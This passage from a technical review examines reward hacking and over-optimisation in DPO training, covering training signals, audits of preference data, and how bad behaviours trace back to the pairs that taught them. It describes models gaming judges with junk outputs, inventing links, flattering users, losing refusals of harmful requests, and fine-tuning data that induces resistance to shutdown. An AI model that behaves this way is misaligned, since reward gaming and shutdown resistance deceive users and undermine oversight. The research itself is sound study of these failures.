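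With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When β was low, most runs peaked after about a quarter of the first epoch, roughly 180 steps. Rafailov and colleagues tested only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peaks may lie somewhat earlier or later. A team that evaluated only the final checkpoint of such a run would see only the lower win rate and might wrongly conclude that training on the data had not helped.

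Smaller models did worse. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's quality fell less, and with IPO it hardly fell at all. Every size used the same learning rate, so part of the difference may be due to that rate suiting the smallest model badly.

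To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is not the β in DPO's loss. The αd term is the gain in quality from moving away from the reference model, and the βd log d term is a reduction in quality that eventually grows faster than the gain. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. If a policy is at its best at a KL divergence of 25 (d = 5), the formula predicts that the whole gain will be gone at a KL divergence of about 185.

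In the RLHF work, R was the score from a trusted reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates instead, and the formula still fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this particular formula. The constants also come from win rates that have already been measured, so a team can't use the formula to predict where its own run will peak.

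Length is an obvious suspect for the decline. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a regression to the policy's own responses on held-out prompts:

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + ε

Here |y| is the length of the response, γ is the average change in the log-ratio per unit of length, and ε is the part of the log-ratio that length doesn't explain. They measured R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length alone explains. It was highest for the smallest model and under the tightest KL constraint. The second result makes R² a poor warning of over-optimisation, because tightly constrained policies are the least likely to have moved past their peak.

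They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the length penalty from Park and colleagues. The model's quality still rose and fell, possibly more sharply than before, so length can't be the only cause.

### Later models show the same pattern

Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and synthetic labels, using the same reward model to label the pairs and later to judge the policy's summaries. With β at 0.01, DPO still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL divergence grew. Wrong labels can't explain this decline, because whatever the reward model preferred was correct by definition.

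A larger model that had already been through chat training also got worse with more training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with β at 0.01, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Even the first pass brought almost no gain, perhaps because the starting model had little to learn from this dataset.

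Given these results, a rise and fall is quite likely when β is low and training continues long enough. But most of the results come from short Reddit summaries and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They don't show where the peak would be for long reasoning answers or for a much larger model.

### Eight signals a team can log

Each pattern that suggests hacking also has an innocent explanation.

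| Signal | What it measures | What hacking can look like | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the margins fit the labels | Drops to nearly zero in the first steps | Consistent labels on clearly different responses |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Nears 100% very early | Rejected responses that are plainly worse |
| Reward margin | Gap between the two implicit rewards | Keeps growing after accuracy levels off | Cleaner labels, or longer responses with more tokens to add up |
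| Chosen log-probability | How likely the policy is to write the chosen texts | Falls while outputs get worse | Probability moves to equally good paraphrases |
| Rejected log-probability | How likely the policy is to write the rejected texts | Falls very far while outputs become long or repetitive | The policy drops real errors |
| KL divergence | How far the policy's own outputs have moved from the reference model | Rises while quality stalls or falls | The pairs teach a large, useful change |
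| Output length | Tokens per response on a fixed set of prompts | Exceeds the length of both responses in typical pairs | Answers now include explanation that users need |
| Output diversity | How much several answers to one prompt differ | Every answer has the same opening or layout | The policy has stopped giving bad answers, or the task requires one format |

### Loss and margin need a common scale

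Losses from runs with different values of β are not comparable, since a low β lets the policy move much further from the reference model for the same loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports runs whose loss curves nearly coincide while their KL divergence differs several-fold. The loss can also stay nearly flat while the policy changes a lot. With β at 0.002, the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.598 when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios (policy to reference) grows from 0 to 100.

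This weakens one of the findings from 2024. Rafailov and colleagues saw no strong relation between a run's loss and its win rate, but their runs used seven values of β, so the losses were on seven different scales. That alone could hide a relation. A team can divide each margin by β before comparing runs, or compute every run's validation loss with the same β, as Kruzhilov does.

The value of β is also an unreliable guide to how far the policy will move. DPO's gradient contains β as a factor, so a very low β makes the updates tiny. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B with plain stochastic gradient descent, KL divergence reached 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 but only 0.54 with β at 0.01, and at the lowest settings the policy hardly moved. Most of these β values are far below those in common use, and AdamW, a more common optimiser, partly hides the effect by rescaling its steps. In Rafailov and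 colleagues' experiments, a lower β did allow more movement. Measuring KL divergence is still safer than inferring it from β.

A very low loss and a large margin can also accompany a better model. Yao and colleagues used agreement between several AI evaluators to filter 54,236 examples down to 1,871. Training on the filtered set ended with a loss of 0.037 and an average margin of 10.96, compared with 0.441 and 1.81 for ordinary KTO. The loss curve would look much like the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw with GPT-4o's responses. But the model scored 7.50 on a chat benchmark, compared with 7.05 when the filter accepted every example. Yao and colleagues warn that the low loss shows only that the model had separated the filtered labels, not that it would generalise.

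Their results also show why margins from different methods shouldn't be plotted together. SimPO, another relative of DPO, ended with an average margin of 40.76 and a loss of 1.046, so it would look like the most successful method by margin but one of the least successful by loss.

### Falling probabilities and rising KL divergence

A fall in the chosen responses' log-probability is hard to interpret because it happens in both good and bad runs, for reasons covered earlier. Pipano and colleagues found that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. The model's summaries were about as good as the starting model's after one pass but much worse after four, so the decline continued both while quality held up and while it dropped. A rise is also hard to interpret. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work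 in which higher likelihood did not reliably go with better performance and sometimes went with worse.

In some tasks, the sign of the chosen reward does seem to matter. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a customer-service agent, based on Qwen3.5 9B, that handles requests by calling software tools. Across 16 DPO configurations, the agent improved when the chosen responses kept a positive implicit reward, but lost existing abilities when that reward turned negative, despite larger margins. Tang concludes that the chosen reward was a better guide to picking a checkpoint than accuracy or margin.

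This seems to conflict with the summarisation results, where quality at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely. The difference may be that a good summary has many paraphrases that can take up the lost probability, whereas a tool call may have only one correct form. If so, a negative chosen reward is a more serious warning for short, exact outputs than for open-ended text. Tang's dataset had only 161 pairs, so the rule needs testing on other tasks.

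KL divergence has the same ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that weights pairs by how likely the current policy is to write them. With β at 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods and had a higher win rate. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) focused training on the critical differences within each pair and reports both more efficient learning and a larger KL divergence. A useful plot therefore shows quality against KL divergence instead of training steps. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares methods this way, training each with four values of β.

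Teams should also check which texts a "KL" curve is measured on. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* measured divergence on the chosen responses of a held-out set. This measurement can miss probability moving to text that appears in no pair, one of the main faults a KL curve might otherwise help reveal. Measuring divergence on samples from the policy avoids the problem.

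The same samples can be used to measure length and diversity. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, describe reward hacking in DPO as lowering the probability of rejected responses too far, which leads to overlong outputs with little variety and to forgotten knowledge. But successful training can also reduce variety. If a policy moves from writing two good answers equally often to writing the better one 80% of the time, the chance that two samples match rises from 50% to 68%. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the outputs and checking whether the missing answers were worse than those that remain.

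A steady output length doesn't rule out hacking either, since quality can still rise and fall when a penalty holds length down.

### Is fast-rising accuracy a warning?

The clearest evidence that it can be comes from *ICON²*, in which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for a model to write both responses in a pair. One used opposed system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a helpless assistant". The other, their own method, shifted the model's hidden vectors as it wrote, slightly towards a desired trait for the chosen response and slightly away from it for the rejected one. They ran DPO on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with β at 0.1 and 128 pairs per step. The table shows reward accuracy during training and the final length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

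| Model and data | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 600 | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, opposed prompts | 83% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2, adjusted vectors | 54% | 71% | 81% | 85% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3, opposed prompts | 87% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, adjusted vectors | 56% | 68% | 83% | 86% | 16.1% |

Before DPO, the win rates were 10.0% for Qwen2 and 5.6% for Llama 3, so the opposed prompts produced almost perfect accuracy but essentially no improvement. Chen and colleagues treat accuracy that quickly reaches 100% as a common sign of reward hacking. They suggest the policy learned superficial cues from the prompts, such as polite phrases in one response and curtness in the other.

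Training made only one pass through the data, so the policy could not have reached 97% by memorising individual pairs and must have found a pattern that most pairs shared. That pattern need not be superficial. One of the negative prompts called for useless, untruthful and offensive answers, which are worse in substance. A fine-tuned chat model seldom writes such answers, so learning to avoid them would raise accuracy without changing what users see. The experiment shows the symptom of reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether the policy learned a shortcut or learned to avoid bad answers it already seldom wrote.

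In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also varied how strongly their own method pushed the rejected responses away from the desired trait. At the strength they recommend, a reward model scored the chosen response higher in 93.5% of pairs, and the average score on six benchmarks was 76.9. At the strongest setting, those figures were 99.8% and 68.8. So making the pairs easier to tell apart made the results worse, which could be because the cues became more obvious or because the rejected responses became too bad for the model to learn from.

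Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between reward accuracy and win rate with DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relation disappeared within each model size. The objection about β doesn't apply here, since accuracy depends only on whether a margin is positive. Noise is a smaller problem. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could have missed a weak relation.

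The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Rafailov and colleagues changed β, the loss, the model size and the amount of training, but used the same summarisation pairs for their main runs, so any shortcut in those pairs was present in all of them. Their result shows that accuracy is a poor way to choose among runs or checkpoints on one dataset. Chen and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed how the pairs were made. Their result suggests that accuracy can reveal something about a dataset when there is another to compare it with.

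A reward accuracy of 97% at step 100 could result from a high learning rate, a capable model, easy prompts, accurate labels, a large difference in quality between the paired responses, or a shortcut. Training the same policy on two datasets with the same prompts and settings rules out the first three explanations. Curci and colleagues did this by replacing the responses in a judged dataset, and found that accuracy rose but benchmark scores did not improve.

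Label noise can still distort such a comparison. If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, a policy that ranks every new pair correctly will score only 80% accuracy. A dataset with perfect labels would then look suspicious beside it, because its accuracy could reach 100%. One control would be to estimate the error rate in the noisier dataset and flip the same share of labels at random in the other. If the accuracy gap disappeared, noise would be enough to explain it, but if the gap remained, the pairs themselves would have to differ in how easy they were to separate.

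Even then, the curves would not show whether the easier dataset was worse, because large, real differences in quality also make responses easy to separate. The comparison becomes informative alongside a test of how the trained models behave. If the model trained on the dataset with higher accuracy is also the better one, the extra accuracy probably reflects something useful. If that model is worse, the next step is to find what makes the dataset's pairs so easy to separate.

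### When the objective improves but recommendations don't

Recommendation is a cleaner test than chat because a program can check whether the model picked the item the user later chose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that language models trained on preference data sometimes improved on their training objective while their recommendations stalled or got worse. It attributes the problem to training behaviour that steers models towards the wrong objective. Its remedy, SIRIUS, adds learning signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones instead of concentrating on a small set of comparisons. SIRIUS improved recommendations on several benchmarks, which supports the diagnosis, although the extra signals might have helped for other reasons.

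Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Position Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, describe a similar failure in more detail. They studied a variant of DPO that compares one chosen item with several rejected items at once, and tested whether the model ranked the correct item above all 20 wrong ones. Adding more rejected items improved accuracy up to a point, but beyond that accuracy dropped sharply even though the training loss kept falling.

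The loss in this variant uses the average implicit reward of the rejected items, so progress on easy items can hide a failure on a hard one. Suppose the model already ranks nine of ten rejected items far below the correct item. If the implicit reward of those nine falls by 1 and that of the tenth rises by 1, the average falls by 0.8. If the correct item's reward stays the same, the margin grows and the loss falls, even though the tenth item, the only serious competitor, is now closer to being ranked first.

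Hu and colleagues saw signs of this during training. They counted the rejected items to which the model still assigned at least as high a probability as to the correct one. Successful training should have reduced their share, but it rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. The increase is small, and some of those items may not have been real mistakes. In these datasets, an item counts as rejected if the user skipped it or never interacted with it, even if they would have liked it.

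Ordinary DPO has one rejected response per pair, but its loss and accuracy are still averages over many pairs. A team could look for the same problem by sorting held-out pairs before training by how much more probability the reference model gives the rejected response than the chosen one. It could then plot accuracy separately for the hardest tenth, along with the share of those pairs in which the trained policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Both plots are useful because a pair can count as correct after only a slight improvement on the reference model. If overall accuracy rises while that share stays flat, most of the apparent progress comes from pairs the model could already rank correctly.

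## What can be found in the preference data before training?

Training curves can suggest that a dataset's labels are too easy to predict, but they require a training run. A developer can examine the preference pairs before training. The easiest check covers only features listed in advance, such as length. Other methods are designed to find patterns that nobody has listed, and some are designed to predict what the trained model will do.

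### A classifier limited to surface features

This check measures how often a program can pick the chosen response while ignoring what the response says. For each response, the program records a set of numbers f, such as the length in tokens, the counts of bullet points, headings and emojis, whether the text opens with a stock phrase, and whether it contains a refusal phrase. It then fits one weight per feature:

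P(A beats B) = σ( w · (f(A) − f(B)) )

The dot stands for a weighted sum of the differences. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a reward that depends only on surface features. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for having a list and 0.3 for each extra 100 tokens. If one response has a list and the other doesn't, and the one with the list is 200 tokens longer, it scores 1.4 higher, and the classifier gives it an 80% chance of being the chosen response. The formula has no constant term because many files store the chosen response first, and a classifier with a constant could reach 100% accuracy by always picking the first response.

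The developer fits the weights on some prompts and measures accuracy on others. Splitting by prompt matters because one prompt often supplies several pairs. If a judge ranks four answers and the winner is paired with each of the others, a random split of the pairs can put the same winning text in both the training and test sets. A classifier that uses word counts could then recognise that text. Near-duplicate prompts should stay in the same set for the same reason.

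The developer should also fit and test a separate classifier for each domain, such as mathematics, code and advice, because a cue that marks the chosen response in one domain and the rejected response in another can look uninformative when the domains are pooled. Training on one domain and testing on another then shows whether a cue is general or specific to a domain.

Overall accuracy barely reflects how well a classifier predicts pairs with rare features. A few list pairs biased Zhang and colleagues' reward model, but predicting all of them correctly instead of half would raise a classifier's overall accuracy by only 0.07 points. So it helps to report, for each feature, how many pairs have it in only one response and how often that response is preferred.

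If the classifier reaches 85% on new prompts, a policy could rank about 85% of such pairs correctly by learning surface features alone. This does not prove that the policy will do so, or that the labels are wrong. Better answers may be longer, and in safety data a refusal phrase may be what the developer wants to teach. A further test is to keep only the pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from an independent reward model. If the classifier still does well on those, the labels probably follow style more than quality. The test is weaker if the reward model shares the judge's bias toward style, because it would then score the more stylish response higher, and the filter would remove pairs whose labels were driven by style.

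A low score shows only that the listed features don't predict the label in a simple additive way. The policy could still learn a feature missing from the list, or a combination of features. Even a score of 60% is high enough to matter, because DPO can turn a preference of that size into a much stronger one.

No fixed threshold separates safe from unsafe data, so the score is most useful for comparing two versions of a dataset with the same prompts. The formatting classifier of Curci and colleagues and the linear classifier in *More is Less*, described earlier, are variants of this check. The linear classifier used no hand-written list, which makes it more sensitive but harder to interpret.

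### Looking for concepts that nobody listed

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of features from the model itself. Before DPO, the method runs both responses in each pair through the model and compares which concepts become active.

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's hidden vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on apologies and another on Markdown tables. Bhalla and colleagues trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 128 active on each token. The dictionary accounted for 83% of the variation in the hidden vectors on the preference data. The method cannot detect anything that lies only in the remaining 17%.

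They applied it to Dolci, the preference data for the Olmo 3 chat models. The main version of the analysis has five steps.

1. For every response, record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 groups, which Bhalla and colleagues treat as concepts.
3. Sort the preference pairs into 512 topics according to the concepts present in either response. This step ignores which response was chosen. Otherwise the topics would already contain the difference that the next steps are meant to test.
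4. Score each pair on each concept. A feature counts +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over the features in the group.
5. Compare the average score inside a topic with the average over all other pairs.

Suppose a concept consists of ten features that respond to refusals. In one pair, six of them pass the threshold only in the rejected response and one only in the chosen response, so the pair scores (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If the average score is −0.30 for requests framed as fiction and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.25. The labels therefore favour refusals less for fiction requests than for others, and DPO is predicted to make refusals of those requests rarer.

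The last step removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, if chosen responses are usually longer, they will activate more features of every kind. A formatting habit equally strong in every topic would therefore also score zero in the ranking, but the surface classifier would easily detect it.

The 512 topics and 814 concepts form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. Bhalla and colleagues recompute each difference on two halves of the data and keep it only if it has the same sign in both. Pure noise would pass half the time, so they also rank the remaining differences by the smaller of their two values. The halves are odd and even rows, so pairs built from the same template can appear in both. Goodfire warns in its public viewer for the Dolci results that the significance scores are inflated and should be used only for ranking.

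A second version starts from the prompts. It groups the features active in prompts, and separately groups features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses vary together. It then tests whether those differences are unusual for prompts that contain a given concept. This can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals would lump together.

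### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO, then had the original and trained models answer prompts from the dataset. For each concept, they compared the shift predicted from the pairs with the actual change in the outputs. A linear fit had an R² of 0.9. Concepts that were more common in chosen responses generally became more common in the model's writing.

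This is strong evidence that the method predicts the broad direction of training, but not that it predicts 90% of bad behaviours. The figure covers one model and one dataset, on prompts that the model had trained on, and the same features were used both to make the predictions and to measure the outcome. Common concepts such as formatting and a typical assistant tone can also produce a good overall fit even if the method misses rare problems. R² was 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. A weaker fit was expected there because many of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

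Movva and colleagues had already used interpretability tools to describe preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). Such a description shows which features are associated with preferred responses, but not whether a model trained on the data will learn them. Bhalla and colleagues present their check against a full DPO run as their main advance over that work. The distinction matters for shortcuts because a feature can predict the label without the policy learning it, for instance when an easier feature already explains the same pairs.

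### Problems in the Dolci data

The most serious finding was a group of pairs in which the prompt wrapped a harmful request in a fictional scenario, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused. Bhalla and colleagues then measured refusals before and after DPO in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained on Dolci and the largest on the similar Tülu 3 data. After DPO, all four refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the drop in refusals was an improvement. Geng and colleagues similarly found that their models became easier to jailbreak after DPO on Tülu's judged data.

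Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account, describes several narrower problems. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links than the earlier model, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented. When users asked grand but meaningless physics questions, the trained model praised them, whereas the earlier model had replied neutrally. Scores on general tests of flattery barely changed, so those tests would have missed this. In another group of preference pairs, the chosen responses were an odd genre of fan fiction that the rejected responses declined to write, which a developer would be unlikely to think of testing for.

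The invented links fit the definition of reward hacking well. Links are a visible sign of a helpful answer, and the model learned to include links that don't lead to a working resource. The refusal problem looks more like wrong labels, since a careful reader who wanted a safe model would reverse many of them.

The problems were easier to find than to fix. The team could restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability. The best fix reduced the links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognise benchmark questions on average, but only the change in links was statistically significant, and the links did not return to their earlier level. Filtering out the fan fiction pairs did not remove that behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar examples in the fine-tuning data, and suggest that DPO amplified what the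 model had already learned from them.

They also ran a test with a known answer, in which they rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning responses and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred text kept mentioning goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a standard set of benchmarks. All four fixes they tried substantially reduced how often it did so.

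Goodfire's goblin test shows that its pipeline can remove a planted problem, but not that it can find one, although Goodfire presents the test as proof of both. The researchers located the goblin concept inside the model using a separate set of responses they had made with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. A test of discovery would give the altered dataset to people who had not been told about the goblins.

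Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models, and is inviting developers to sign up for early access. But the Dolci data and the viewer are public, so outsiders can inspect the flagged pairs.

### Can a language model read the data and predict the result?

A simpler method is to give a capable language model a sample of the pairs and ask what training on them would do. Goodfire argues that this model has to guess what another model will learn, whereas Goodfire's own method measures the concepts that the other model already uses. The company's account does not support this claim with a direct comparison of the two methods. Two other studies tested language models as readers of data with hidden effects, but both used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

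In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that never mention pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom but were built to make a model prefer one of them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any of the four preferences, partly because people and language models had already screened the data to remove visible hints. A dataset can pass such a screen and still have a large effect. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 14B named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%.

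Their alternative averages the model's hidden vectors over the training examples. It then adds a multiple of that average to the hidden vectors while the untrained model answers questions such as "What is your favourite animal?". If the examples share a weak tendency, the average should contain it, and adding the average should make it easier to see in the answers. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B gave the planted answer.

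| Planted preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions were close, one had the right direction but missed almost all of the change, and one had the wrong direction. The New York case is odd, because fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also cut that answer to 0.8%. Choosing the multiple is a more basic problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer could not identify without already knowing the outcome of training. The method can therefore flag a possible effect in about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it can't yet predict how large the effect will be. For preference pairs, a natural version would add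 the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which would cancel whatever the two sides share.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, an automated search for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways someone reading them would not expect. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

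Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and picked one behaviour from the list of eight. All three missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the datasets. In a smaller study of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset actually induced in 63% of trials, and the best GPT-5.6 setting did so in 86%.

Those two figures make the task look easier than it was. Most datasets induced several of the eight behaviours, so a random guess was right half the time. When the AI reader missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. On the intended behaviour alone, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the AI reader 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

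The AI reader therefore learned something from the text, and considerably more than the experts did. However, it knew that every dataset had a side effect and could choose from a short list, advantages that a real auditor would lack. On the other hand, the search had favoured datasets that fooled AI readers, so ordinary data should be easier for them to judge. Some of the effects were small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

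Ye and colleagues cite a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset. Each selected pair is only slightly correlated with a target trait, but training on them together shifts the model strongly. Reading the pairs one at a time would be a poor defence, because no single pair looks wrong.

A language model can thus help identify patterns that are visible in the text, provided that something else directs it to the right pairs. Bhalla and colleagues used statistics to select groups of pairs, then had GPT-5 mini describe what the examples in each group had in common. A problem that affects 260 of 260,000 pairs would appear about once in a random sample of 1,000, and a reader would have little reason to notice it.

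### Labels that contradict each other

Some faults show up only when a pair is compared with similar pairs. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) look for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. For each pair, they find its neighbours, the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They show a language model one neighbour with its label as a worked example, and measure how much this changes the probability the model gives to the original pair's recorded label. If the neighbours make that label much less likely, it may be wrong.

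The method flags pairs whose average shift is unusually low or unusually high compared with their neighbours. The pairs with high shifts mostly have labels to which the model initially gave a very low probability, so almost any example raised it. A second language model then compares each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

Song and colleagues tested this on 160,800 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Scoring all of them took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. The second model judged 32.4% of the flagged pairs faulty, compared with 14.9% of randomly selected pairs. During DPO, the policy's reward accuracy on the confirmed faulty pairs stayed at about 41%, below chance, because the policy was learning the opposite of those labels from the rest of the data.

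Repairing the labels raised reward accuracy on the original test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run for each version. Reward accuracy is also a weak measure of behaviour, as explained earlier. The verdicts on the labels are uncertain too. When three frontier models from different companies checked flagged pairs in the test set, all three agreed on only 48%.

The main limit of this audit on synthetic data is that a consistent bias creates no contradictions. Labels from a judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass perfectly, and so could strong-against-weak pairs whose labels follow model size. The audit detects noise and isolated reversals. Removing them may even do harm, because conflicting labels are one of the few things that stop DPO from widening a margin without limit.

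### Where a label came from

Recording which generator wrote each response can reveal the worst cases of leakage, because the developer can then count how often each generator beats each of the others. If one generator wins every time in every domain, the labels don't reflect any judgement of the individual texts. The dataset should also record the judge and its instructions, so that the developer can tell whether a strange group of labels comes from one faulty source.

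*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) makes every label traceable to stored reasons. Llama 3.3 70B answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is chosen. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored answers and see which answer it depended on.

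When the same language model judged the pairs directly, it reversed 93 of 443 labels. This is a large disagreement for a single model using nearly the same criteria, although it doesn't show which labels were right. The developer can use the stored answers to check each step separately, whereas a direct judge would give them only a verdict.

Some of those steps were unreliable. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers about 200 prompts with the most common answer from six people. On whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, the model's answer was yes and the people's was no in 43 cases, and the reverse never happened. For sensitive topics, the rules treat a refusal as justified when the user wants such instructions, so these errors could teach the policy to refuse too much, even though every label is reproducible.

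The dataset also shows why an audit of origin doesn't replace the surface classifier. Of its 465 pairs, 375 prefer a response that complies over one that refuses, so a classifier that always picked the response without a refusal phrase would be right about 81% of the time. Some of this preference is intended, since most of the rejected refusals were responses to harmless prompts. But a policy could fit most of the labels by refusing less often in general, without learning when a refusal is justified.

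### Which weaknesses of a judge will matter?

Developers can also test the judge before it labels anything, for example by checking if it accepts empty or nonsensical answers. Such tests often find many weaknesses, and it is not obvious which ones training will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this question in reinforcement learning, using language models to judge whether a policy's mathematical answers were correct. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

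They predict the first weakness to be exploited with a single product, which they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose bad pattern A appears in 2% of the policy's responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, while bad pattern B appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, A receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step and B about 1.2. Training therefore reinforces A sooner, even though B would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

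Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments with seven judges and a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The policy exploited a weakness in 12 of them, and the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward, so an undeserved reward had more influence. Exposure predicts only which pattern appears first. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first.

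The researchers had to plant the bad patterns by fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original policy's more than 170,000 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. The experiment therefore shows which loophole comes first once a policy already uses several, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary policy would find one.

The result doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where the pairs must already contain the pattern. A similar product of two rates may still be useful when a judge labels the data, with the generators' rate of writing a pattern replacing the policy's. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that Zephyr did not acquire GPT-4's strong preference for bold text, which was rare in Zephyr's training pairs. Repeated self-ranking is the closest match to the reinforcement learning setting, because the policy writes the responses for each round. A developer could measure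 both rates on a few thousand responses before each round, but Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction only in reinforcement learning.

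## Can a bad behaviour be traced to the pairs that taught it?

Once a trained model has misbehaved, a developer can search its training data for the pairs that taught the behaviour, which is called data attribution. This search is narrower than an audit before training, which has to consider everything the data might teach. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2, whose DPO data contain 378,341 synthetic pairs. To make each pair, models from a pool of 20 answered a prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

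Xiao and Aranguri traced how a model responds to harmful requests followed by a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused these requests with or without the instruction. After DPO, it still refused the bare requests but sometimes complied when the instruction was included. They took 120 such prompts from a public collection of real chats, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm. The share of harmful responses rose from close to zero before DPO to about 7.6% after it, and reached 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

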